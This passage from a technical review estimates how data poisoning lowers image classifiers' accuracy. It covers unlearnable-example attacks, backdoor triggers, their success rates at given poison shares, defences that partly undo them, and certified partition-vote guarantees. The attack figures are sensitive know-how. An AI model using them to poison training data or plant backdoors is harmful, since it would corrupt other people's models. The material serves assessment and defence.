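where c is the number of classes, d the number of pixel values and δ the size of the change as a fraction of the full range. For CIFAR-10 this guarantees nothing until δ reaches about 73/255, although 8/255 was enough in practice. For 130,000 images in 100 classes at 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee starts near 12/255. The formula shows why larger images make a cue easier to find, but it is too cautious to predict how large a change the attacker needs.

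Adding the cue to test images shows whether a network relies on it. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) did this for four kinds of class-specific change in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*. Accuracy was 86% to 100% when the cue matched the true class and 0% to 6% when it belonged to another class.

The explanation fits some methods less well. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, added changes taken from training images to unrelated test images. The network predicted the class associated with the change 96% of the time with their own method, but only 18% of the time with robust error-minimising noise. The cue in that noise therefore seems to work only in combination with the original picture.

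### When every image is altered

Huang and colleagues computed their changes with a ResNet-18, limited them to δ = 8, and applied them to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained new networks for 60 epochs and tested them on clean images. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 95% to 19.9% when each image had its own change, and to 16.4% when all images of a class shared one. The same altered images reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to between 13% and 20%, so the attacker did not need to know the victim's architecture.

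Repeating the attack gives quite different results. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, got 32.8% with their own version, which made a separate change to each image. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, list 13.2% for the same type of attack, network, dataset and bound. A forecast for a fully altered dataset should therefore allow for an error of at least ten points either way.

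Huang and colleagues used **error-minimising** changes, which lower the training loss on each image. An image whose loss is already near zero produces almost no gradient, so the network learns little from it. Huang and colleagues also tested **error-maximising** changes, which raise the loss. When each image had its own error-maximising change, the network learned almost normally. When all the images in a class shared one, the network stopped learning, but only after its accuracy had reached 50%.

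They concluded that only error-minimising changes work image by image, but Fowl and colleagues overturned this later in 2021. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that the stronger error-maximising attack from Fowl and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%. That is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must have learned something about the test images. One explanation is that the attack gives a cat picture features that networks associate with dogs, while its label remains "cat". A network trained on such pictures learns to label dog features "cat", and then misclassifies real dogs. Liu and colleagues describe another attack that makes a network swap classes in this way, and warn that a network with low accuracy may still have learned something.

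How well altered images fool an already trained network doesn't predict how much accuracy a new network will lose when trained on them. In one case that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, the images fooled four trained networks 91% of the time on average, yet a network trained on them reached 80% accuracy. Random class patterns fooled the trained networks only 12% of the time, but training on them left the new network with 11.6% accuracy.

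### The share of altered images

If the altered images teach the network nothing and do not interfere with the rest, then

clean accuracy = A((1 − λ)n),

where A(m) is the accuracy after training on m clean images. Huang and colleagues measured this learning curve for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with the accuracy after training on the mixture.

| Share altered, λ | Clean images left | Trained on clean images alone | Mixture, one change per image | Mixture, one change per class |
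|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95% | – | – |
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% (guessing) | 19.93% | 16.42% |

At λ = 80% the rule predicts a loss of 10.7 points, and the measured losses were 8.1 and 7.7. The collapse comes only when almost no clean images are left, because the learning curve is flat for large datasets and steep for very small ones. The error rate of the networks trained on clean images alone is close to

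5.05% × (1 − λ)^(−0.7),

which is within 0.7 points of every measurement in the table with clean images left. At λ = 90% it predicts about 75% accuracy. It must fail somewhere beyond that, since at 99% it gives an error rate above 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change with 90% of the images altered. Networks trained on only the 5,000 clean images reached between 69% and 71% accuracy in five runs, while those trained on clean and altered images together reached between 70% and 82%. The networks evidently still learned something from some of the altered images. The ranking of attacks when every image is altered does not predict their ranking when some images are clean. A method called SEP caused the lowest accuracy, 8.9%, when every image was altered, but the highest, 82.5%, when a tenth were clean.

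The rule assumes that the attacker alters images at random. When Huang and colleagues altered only the birds, which are 10% of CIFAR-10, the network misclassified most test birds and did about as well as before on the other classes. Predicting the loss therefore requires counting the remaining clean images separately for each class.

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the rule. One step of gradient descent with step size s changes the loss on clean examples by about

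−s (clean gradient) · [λ (altered gradient) + (1 − λ) (clean gradient)].

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the loss changes by −s(1 − λ) times the squared length of the clean gradient. The altered images then only reduce the effect of each step. At λ = 90%, each step has a tenth of the effect it would have with clean images alone, but the full set provides ten times as many steps per epoch.

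The gradients became nearly perpendicular only during training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from between 0.62 and 0.73 before training to within 0.1 of zero after ten epochs. These networks had trained only on altered images, so the measurements support the assumption for mixtures only indirectly.

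### Larger changes

An attacker can make the rule fail by having the altered images interfere with what the network learns from the clean ones. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025; first released in 2024) presents an attack that steers training towards the weights of a deliberately bad network, much as Gradient Canceling steers it towards target parameters. Yu and Sakuma describe it as the first to lower accuracy by more than 30% when only some images are altered. The table compares their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reached 94.2% accuracy on clean data, with the learning curve of Huang and colleagues.

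| Share altered, λ | Clean images alone | δ = 8 | δ = 16 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 90.9% | 78.0% | 60.2% |

The attack does clearly better than the rule predicts with a bound of 25, which lets each pixel value change by a tenth of its range, but no better with the usual bound of 8. It is unclear whether it does better with a bound of 16, because Yu and Sakuma set aside part of the dataset for the attacker. If they divided all 50,000 images, the victim had only about 5,600 clean ones at λ = 80%, for which the fitted curve gives about 76%.

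That objection does not apply to a second experiment, in which the attacker knew the victim's clean images and needed no separate set. At λ = 80% and δ = 25, accuracy was 57.8%, while seven older methods left it between 86% and 94%. The victim would have lost about ten of the 36 points even without poisoning, because it had only 10,000 clean images. Yu and Sakuma compare every result with a network trained on the full clean dataset, so their figures include both the effect of the poison and the effect of having fewer clean images.

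Other attacks also do more damage with a larger bound, but people can see larger changes more easily. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the greater damage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with and without a filter that removes fine detail from the images.

### Training time

A network trained on altered images can become accurate and then lose most of that accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 altered versions of CIFAR-10, including these:

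| Change to the images | Highest clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, one per image | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Error-maximising, one per image | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Fine random pattern, one per class | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Coarse random pattern, one per class | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The peak tends to be lower when the network learns the cue sooner, because until then it learns about the objects as usual. Gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues fit this account. For the error-maximising attack of Fowl and colleagues, the cosine between clean and altered gradients was above 0.9 for the first three epochs, so training on altered images also improved the network on clean ones. The cosine fell to 0.06 in the fourth epoch. For error-minimising changes, it was already slightly negative in the first epoch.

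Perpendicular gradients would explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why it falls. Accuracy falls only if some steps make the network worse on clean images, which happens when the cosine between the gradients is negative. The cosine was −0.17 in the seventh epoch of the error-maximising run.

Stopping early can therefore preserve a lot of accuracy, but the victim needs clean images to know when to stop. A held-out part of the corrupted data was good enough when the labels were wrong, but it is useless here because the held-out images also contain the cue. Zhu and colleagues found that networks scoring between 10% and 15% on clean images scored nearly 100% on altered validation images. For the error-maximising attack, an assessor should predict an accuracy of about 57% if the victim has a clean validation set and about 8% if not.

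### Filters instead of added patterns

CUDA, an attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, blurs all images of a class with the same small filter and uses a different filter for each class. The blur is especially well suited as a shortcut for a convolutional network because applying one filter after another is equivalent to applying a single combined filter. The blur therefore changes the response of every first-layer filter at every position in the image, and shifting or cropping the image does not remove it.

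A ResNet-18 trained on images blurred with a different filter for each class reached 18.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% when trained on clean data. Blurring alone causes little of this loss, because the network still reached 90.5% when one filter blurred all ten classes. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred each test image with the filter for its class, the first network's accuracy rose to 99.9%, but it fell to 2.5% when they used filters from other classes.

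The perturbation bound is a poor measure of this blurring attack because blurring changes pixels most at sharp edges. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change in a blurred image averaged 54% of the pixel range, compared with 3% for error-minimising changes. When Liu and colleagues clipped the blur to δ = 8, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 87.5%. Results for unclipped blurring therefore should not be used to predict the loss under a bound of 8.

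Like the other attacks, CUDA is weaker when only some of the images are poisoned. With between 20% and 80% of the images blurred, accuracy was within 1.4 points of that from training on the clean images alone. The clean-only figures are identical to those Huang and colleagues published, so this comparison is not an independent check of the learning curve.

### How much accuracy the victim can recover

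The main objection to these forecasts is that the objects remain visible in the altered images, so a victim who removes the cue can still learn from them. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of removing it from fully altered CIFAR-10 data: converting the images to greyscale, applying strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and adversarial training. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly to raise its loss before the network learns from it, which makes faint patterns unreliable. The table shows clean accuracy for a ResNet-18.

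| Training images | Ordinary training | Greyscale | Strong JPEG compression | Adversarial training, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| Error-minimising | 24.8% | 89.2% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Error-maximising | 19.1% | 19.4% | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 12.9% | 17.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% |

Compression and adversarial training restored most of the accuracy in all three cases, while greyscale worked only against the error-minimising changes. The first two methods also lower accuracy on clean data, by 8 and 11 points, and adversarial training is slow. A victim who uses either of them against a δ = 8 attack should expect to lose roughly 8 to 15 points instead of 70 or more.

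Attackers can adapt to a particular defence. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced the robust error-minimising changes, which lower the loss even during adversarial training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, these changes held accuracy to 42.8% when the victim trained against changes of up to 4/255, but accuracy recovered to 82.7% when the victim raised that limit to 8/255. Zhu and colleagues proved that an attacker can preserve an easy cue if the attack's bound is more than four times the victim's. For a δ = 8 attack, the proof applies only if the victim's limit is below 2/255, although the attack still did harm at 4/255 in the experiment.

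CUDA withstands adversarial training better, with accuracies between 19% and 51% across the settings Sadasivan and colleagues tried. Kim and Sandoval-Segura then found that two simple operations largely undo CUDA's effect on CIFAR-10. Randomly varied sharpening raised accuracy from 23% to 29%, removing fine detail raised it to 37%, and combining the two raised it to 78.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the combination reached only 43%, compared with 82% on clean data.

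More recent attacks are designed to withstand several defences at once. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) argues that defenders can easily defeat fixed patterns, and its method spreads the cue over both pixel values and colours.

Most of these experiments used networks trained from random weights, as *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out. Many developers start from a network pretrained on other images, which can already recognise objects before it is trained on the cue. On data poisoned with CUDA, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 18.5% accuracy, while a pretrained one reached 42.4% when Sadasivan and colleagues retrained all its weights and 48.2% when they retrained only the last layer. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) proposes changes that tie the cue to wrong classes to overcome this advantage. Unless the attacker has prepared for pretraining, a loss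 measured on a network trained from scratch probably overstates the loss for a pretrained one.

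## Backdoor poison and why clean accuracy hardly changes

Suppose an attacker builds a backdoor by stamping a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelling them "airplane". The square is an easy cue, like the class patterns that ruin a fully altered dataset, but only a few images carry it. It doesn't help the network classify the other 95%, so the network still has to learn what birds and ships look like. An ordinary test set doesn't contain these squares, so clean accuracy gives no sign of the attack.

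An assessor also needs the attack success rate, which is the share of test images from other classes that the network assigns to the attacker's class once they bear the trigger. Images from the attacker's class don't count, because the attacker's answer is correct for them. The rate is not zero for a clean network. If a network already mistakes 11% of birds for airplanes, a trigger meant to make it classify birds as airplanes will have a success rate of 11% even if the trigger has no effect. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples.

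### A race between the trigger and the real features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that a small convolutional network can learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy. They model an image as P separate patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class, another holds strong random noise, and the rest hold weaker noise. The feature is one of K equally common vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. It appears unchanged in images of class +1 and with its sign reversed in images of class −1. The attacker takes n_p of the n training images, all from one class, overwrites a background patch in each with a trigger of length s, and gives them the other class's label.

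The network applies C filters to every patch, passes each result through a smooth activation function and adds up the outputs. The sign of the sum gives the predicted class. Gradient descent adjusts only the filters, starting from small random weights.

Training then works like a race. Each feature appears in about n/K images and the trigger in n_p, so the filters turn towards whichever has the stronger combination of frequency and length. The theorem requires the trigger to win:

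n_p s² ≫ n/K, or equivalently λs² ≫ 1/K.

With 100 features, for example, each appears in 1% of the images. A trigger as long as a feature needs a poison share well above 1%, while one three times as long needs a share well above 0.11%.

The theorem also requires the trigger to be at right angles to every feature, at least about as long as a feature, and no longer than the main noise. The number of poisoned images must be at least some constant, but must become a negligible share of the training set as the set grows. There must be enough images for the network to learn every feature, and nP²K must be far smaller than √d.

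Under these conditions, after enough training, the error rate on clean images and the share of triggered images that escape the attacker's class are both at most of order

nP²KC/poly(d),

where poly(d) is an unspecified power of d. Both approach zero as d grows. A network trained on clean data has the same bound on its clean error and needs about the same number of steps to learn the features. The predicted accuracy loss is therefore zero in the limit.

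The relabelled images do little harm to clean accuracy for two reasons. First, each still contains its original feature, and training on it with the wrong label makes the filters worse, but clean images with the same feature far outnumber it. Second, the network learns the trigger first and can then fit the false labels without changing what it has learned about the features. When Li and Liu poisoned 5% of a CIFAR-10 training set, the loss on triggered images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs.

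The theorem explains the mechanism but can't be used to make numerical predictions for a real network. With 6,000 training images, a single feature and the minimum of three patches, nP²K is 54,000. Each patch would then need far more than 2.9 billion values for the theorem to apply, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Tests with visible and invisible triggers

Li and Liu tested their conclusions on two real two-class tasks, training a LeNet to tell the digits 0 and 5 apart and a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the trigger's opacity. At zero opacity only the poisoned images' labels are changed, so the attack amounts to ordinary label errors, and the "attack success rate" is the error rate on one class. The table shows results for the ResNet-18 with 6,000 training images and a single-patch trigger.

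| Poison share λ | Clean accuracy, invisible trigger | Attack success, invisible trigger | Clean accuracy, visible trigger | Attack success, visible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.15% | 11.5% | 88.90% | 41.1% |
| 3% | 88.60% | 11.7% | 88.60% | 99.1% |
| 5% | 87.05% | 14.8% | 88.60% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 86.20% | 16.1% | 89.10% | 100.0% |

With the invisible trigger, clean accuracy fell by about 3 points as poisoning rose from 1% to 10%. A network that memorised every wrong label would have lost about 8 points. With the visible trigger, clean accuracy did not fall, although the attacker had changed just as many labels. The network could use the visible trigger to tell the relabelled images from the rest.

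For any given training set size, clean accuracy on the digits varied by at most 0.22 points between 1% and 10% poison. On CIFAR-10 it moved up and down by one to three points without a trend. On a test set of 2,000 images, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the accuracy lost to a backdoor can easily be too small to detect.

The number of poisoned images may predict attack success better than their share does. On the digits, the smallest share tested that gave a success rate above 95% was 4% with 4,000 training images (160 poisoned images), 3% with 6,000 (180), and 2% with 8,000 (160) or 10,000 (200). The required number hardly grew while the training set more than doubled, although with only 2,000 training images, 200 poisoned ones gave a success rate of just 69%. The condition λs² ≫ 1/K would suggest a fixed share instead, but these results do not contradict the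 theorem, which shows only that the condition is sufficient for a backdoor.

### Poison share and regularisation in linear models

Linear regression allows an explicit formula for the attack's strength. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse n examples of p random numbers each, half with the label +1 and half with −1. The attacker adds a trigger of length s to a share λ of the examples and changes their labels from −1 to +1. For a new example with the trigger, the model's output follows a bell curve. Without regularisation, its average is proportional to

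s²λ/(1 + s²λ),

and its spread depends mainly on p/n. The attack succeeds when the output is above zero. The success rate starts at 50%, rises in proportion to λ while λ is small, and then levels off. With s = 10, for instance, 1% poison already produces half the maximum average output. The labels in this model have nothing to do with the examples, so there is no clean accuracy to lose and the formula predicts only attack success.

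Regularisation reduces both the model's response to the trigger and the random spread of the outputs, so it can raise or lower the attack's success rate. The theory predicts that stronger regularisation tends to help the attacker at MNIST's ratio of pixels to images and about 1% poison. Granziol and Flynn saw the same tendency in a deep network on CIFAR-10, where less weight decay reduced attack success at normal learning rates and low poison shares. The poison share affects how much weight the model gives the trigger far more than regularisation does.

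Their most precise check used linear regression on MNIST with 10% poison and a trigger of one pixel. They fitted the model with that pixel blacked out, then predicted how much the squared error would fall once the model could use it:

fall in total squared error = (x · e)² / (x · r).

Here x lists the pixel's values across the training set, e the errors the first model made, and r the part of x that the other pixels cannot reproduce. The formula predicted a fall in mean squared error of 0.850429, and the measured fall was 0.850399. Close agreement is expected because the formula is exact for linear regression, but it predicts error on the poisoned training data, not clean accuracy. On clean test images, accuracy was 85.5% when the model could not use the trigger pixel and 86.0% when it could, so here too the false labels did slightly less harm with the pixel available.

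Granziol and Flynn say their theory does not extend to deep networks, but they found a similar steep rise and plateau when they trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates.

| Poison share λ | Clean accuracy, rate 0.03 | Attack success, rate 0.03 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.01 | Attack success, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88.90% | 77.24% | 84.85% | 2.38% |
| 1% | 89.38% | 95.38% | 84.09% | 90.22% |
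| 10% | 88.65% | 98.64% | 84.22% | 97.94% |
| 30% | 86.68% | 99.32% | 82.08% | 98.87% |

At 0.1% poison, the backdoor either worked or almost completely failed, depending on the learning rate. Clean accuracy barely changed until the poison's share reached 30%.

A linear model may also underestimate how easily a convolutional network learns a faint trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compare a linear classifier with a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of a learned feature. If the poison share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate, but the neuron needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. They confirmed these rates mainly on data simulated from the averages and variation of real image sets.

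In both models, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to λ² when λ is small. The effects proportional to λ cancel because the two classes are equally common and one gains as much accuracy as the other loses. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level while the accuracy of each class shifts, which is a reason to examine the classes separately.

### How much attack success varies

Backdoor attacks that leave similar clean accuracy can have very different success rates. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned versions of either CIFAR-10 or a set of 4,242 flower photographs. They replaced 10% of the attacker's target class with triggered images from other classes, which is about 2% of the flower training set and 1% of CIFAR-10. Across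 four kinds of trigger, the average success rate ranged from 6% to 90%, and was highest for a faint wave pattern across the whole image. For a given network and dataset, clean accuracy usually differed by no more than two percentage points between triggers. The exception was a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 69% with the wave pattern and 74% with the other triggers.

The attack succeeded more often when the triggered images came from many classes than when the same number came from one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate against a ResNet-50 was 97% with many source classes and 58% with one, while clean accuracy was about the same. Truong and colleagues also found that training for a few more epochs on a small clean dataset cut success rates to 18% or less in their main comparison, with little effect on accuracy. Someone who measures only clean accuracy can therefore miss both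 the attack and its removal.

Khan and Abusaqer compared backdoors with random label errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They tested logistic regression, another linear classifier and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. At poison shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, every backdoor had a success rate of at least 96.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. With 20% poison on MNIST, logistic regression lost 7.05 points to random label errors but only 0.25 to the backdoor. Backdoors can therefore succeed with little loss of clean accuracy in models other than neural networks, but the study did not measure that loss in a convolutional network.

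### When clean accuracy does fall

A backdoor costs accuracy if the network cannot tell triggered images from clean ones, or if too few clean images remain. Both causes appear in a bound proved by Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*:

clean risk ≤ (risk on the poisoned mixture)/(1 − λ) + overlap term.

Risk here measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones. The first term reflects the share of clean images in the mixture, 1 − λ. Even if all the error fell on them, their average risk would be at most 1/(1 − λ) times that of the whole mixture, a factor of 1.11 at 10% poison and 2 at 50%. The overlap term depends on how often clean images vary in the trigger's direction by at least a quarter of the trigger's length. It shrinks as the trigger gets stronger and is smallest when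 clean images hardly vary in that direction.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues with a small square trigger support this. When the square's pixel value was raised from 15 to 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, a ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90% to 93%, and attack success rose from 87% to 99%. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 89% with a very faint square and 99% with a pixel value of 30. Making the trigger less visible to people may therefore lower clean accuracy and make the attack easier to notice.

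Accuracy probably fell at 30% poison in Granziol and Flynn's experiments because the network had fewer clean images to learn from. If the poison replaced clean images, as it did in their MNIST tests, only 70% of the clean set remained. The learning curve fitted earlier to another ResNet on CIFAR-10 implies that losing 30% of the clean images multiplies the error rate by 0.7^(−0.7), or about 1.28. The network trained at the higher learning rate would then lose about 3 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 2.2 points it lost between 0.1% and 30% poison.

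## Bounding the worst case

The predictions so far all depend on knowing the type of poison in the training set. An assessor who knows only how many examples an attacker could have poisoned must rely on bounds. Results in learning theory give an upper limit on the accuracy that any training method can guarantee under attack. For some training methods, it is also possible to prove that at least a certain share of test images will still be classified correctly, whatever the attacker does with that number of examples.

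### A limit on every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the classical limit for problems with two classes. In their model, each training example is clean with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise it comes from an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's current state. A learner that must work for any distribution of images can guarantee an error rate below ε only if λ < ε/(1 + ε). Solving for ε, no learner can be sure of an error rate below

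λ/(1 − λ),

which is the poison ratio ρ. With λ = 5%, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

A simplified version of the proof shows where this number comes from. Take 1,000 training examples, of which 50 are poison. Suppose one image makes up 5.3% of the clean data, appearing 50 times among the 950 clean examples, and nothing else in the data reveals whether it shows a cat or a dog. If it is a cat, the attacker adds 50 copies labeled "dog", and if it is a dog, 50 copies labeled "cat". The training set is the same in both cases, so whichever label the learner picks, it is wrong in one of them and misclassifies 5.3% of new images. A larger training set with the same proportions doesn't help.

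The learner can do better by randomizing its answers. If it says "cat" half the time, its expected error is 2.6% in both cases. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomized learners can in general get arbitrarily close to half the classical limit with a reasonable number of examples. The limit is higher if the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt, a model called "nasty noise". The table gives the lowest error rates that a learner can guarantee with λ = 5%, ignoring error from limited data.

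| What the attacker controls | Fixed answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of the examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Any 5% of the examples | 10% | 7.5% |
| The labels of any 5% of the examples | 10% | 5% |

In the second row, a learner that also has enough trustworthy unlabelled images can reduce the 7.5% to 5%. The gap between the two kinds of attacker can widen when the learner's computing time is limited. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which fast algorithms tolerate many times more poison if the attacker can't choose which examples to corrupt. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption.

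Accuracy on natural images can be better than the classical limit because these images rarely meet its conditions. The proof needs a single image that makes up several per cent of the data, but most photographs in a dataset appear only once. Blanc shows that without such repeated images, a learner that tosses the coin once for each image and keeps the answer does about as well as one that tosses it every time. Other pictures of cats also help a learner decide whether a disputed picture shows a cat, which the worst case rules out.

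The limit describes the best possible learner, and an ordinary network can do much worse. Crafted attacks have lowered the accuracy of residual networks by more than 10 percentage points while poisoning less than 3% of the training data. In theory, a deterministic learner can reach the classical limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, provided it chooses from a restricted set that includes the true rule. A large convolutional network can fit almost any labels, so its set of possible rules is too broad for this guarantee to be meaningful.

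### Splitting the training set and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a training method with a guarantee that does apply to convolutional networks. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training image to one of k parts by a rule that uses only the image itself. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder. Adding or removing other images can't move it to a different part.
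2. Train one network on each part. Sort the images first and fix the random starting weights, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Show a new image to all k networks and choose the class with the most votes. In a tie, choose the class with the lower number.

An added or removed training example affects only one part, and therefore only one network. In the worst case, that network switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the winner's lead by two. The answer for an image therefore can't change if the number of added and removed examples is less than half the lead, or exactly half if the winner would also win a tie.

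Suppose that 1,200 networks vote on a picture of a 7, with 900 votes for "7", 200 for "1" and the rest scattered. To overcome the lead of 700, the attacker has to switch 350 votes from "7" to "1". That produces a tie, which "1" wins because it has the lower number, so the guarantee covers 349 additions or removals of training images. Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers only 174 altered images.

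The proof makes no assumption about the poison. It covers removing poisoned examples as well as adding them, so an assessor can apply it to a training set that may already contain poison. If the top class leads by 700 votes among networks trained on that set, removing up to 349 poisoned examples would not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

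### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that provably stay correct under a given number of changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports it for Levine and Feizi's method. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, it falls slowly at first:

| Examples added or removed | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
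|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 95.8% | 94.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 61.8% |

It reaches 50% at 448 changes, or 0.75% of the training set. The guarantees for CIFAR-10 are much weaker:

| Examples added or removed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parts | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 parts | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 25.8% | 13.6% |

With 50 parts, certified accuracy drops to 50% at nine changes, which is 0.018% of the training set. With k parts, the method can't guarantee any prediction against more than k/2 changes, so the limit for 50 parts is 25. Using more parts raises this limit but gives each network fewer training images. On CIFAR-10, a single network is 56% accurate when trained on 1,000 images and 35% accurate when trained on 200. With 1,000 parts of 50 images each, the vote is correct for only 44.5% of test images, even without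 poison. The method therefore guarantees almost nothing to an assessor who suspects that 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, is poisoned.

The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. A small convolutional network reaches 99.13% on MNIST when it trains on the whole dataset, but a vote of 1,200 such networks reaches 95.53% and a vote of 3,000 reaches 93.15%. The loss is far larger on CIFAR-10, where residual networks trained on the full dataset reach about 95% and the vote of 50 networks reaches 70%, a drop of about 25 points.

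The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every network can learn general visual features from all of them and needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 wrong labels, or 0.8% of the training set. Knowing what the attacker cannot change can therefore make the guarantee much stronger, even when the attack itself is unknown.

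### Later improvements

The vote's guarantee is conservative because it assumes that every poisoned example changes the vote of a network that was voting for the winner. Finite Aggregation, the method in the 2022 paper, relaxes this assumption. It divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several networks, say 32. A poisoned example then affects 32 networks out of a much larger number, but some of them were not voting for the winner, so the lead shrinks by less than in the worst case. For ten changes to the CIFAR-10 training data, the method raised certified accuracy from 46.4% to 50.3%. Ordinary accuracy was about the same, but the victim had to train 1,600 networks instead of 50.

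In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop another cautious assumption, that a single wrong label is enough to change a network's vote. They calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the overall vote. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten parts analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels than 1,000 parts under the older analysis. The result covers only label changes, and the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width. Networks of ordinary size required a looser method.

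Other guarantees come from adding randomness to training. The victim trains many networks on random samples of the data, with random noise added to the images or labels, and takes their most common answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the poisoned and clean training sets look much alike after randomisation, so the answers can't differ much. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) provides a general method for calculating such guarantees. It can combine limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the change to each image, the label changes and the size of a trigger. It therefore suits an attacker with a perturbation bound better than the partition vote does, since the partition vote treats a barely altered image like an arbitrary one. The framework covers altered examples but not added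 or deleted ones.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The weak results on CIFAR-10 could be a fault of the method or a property of the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the task is mostly responsible. Take one test image, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner gets it right with some fixed probability. Their conjecture is that with a training set of N examples, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of

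N/n

poisoned examples. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can both add and remove examples, can push the chance of a correct answer down to 1/c, the level of random guessing. "On the order of" allows for a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify.

For example, if an image takes n = 1,000 examples to learn and the training set has N = 50,000, then N/n is 50. With 50 poisoned examples in the training set, a random sample of 1,000 contains one on average, so a learner that draws enough data to classify the image will often draw poison too. The conjecture also implies that difficult images are easier to attack, because n is larger for them.

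Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems, assuming in each that the learner really does learn from the data and treats the classes even-handedly:

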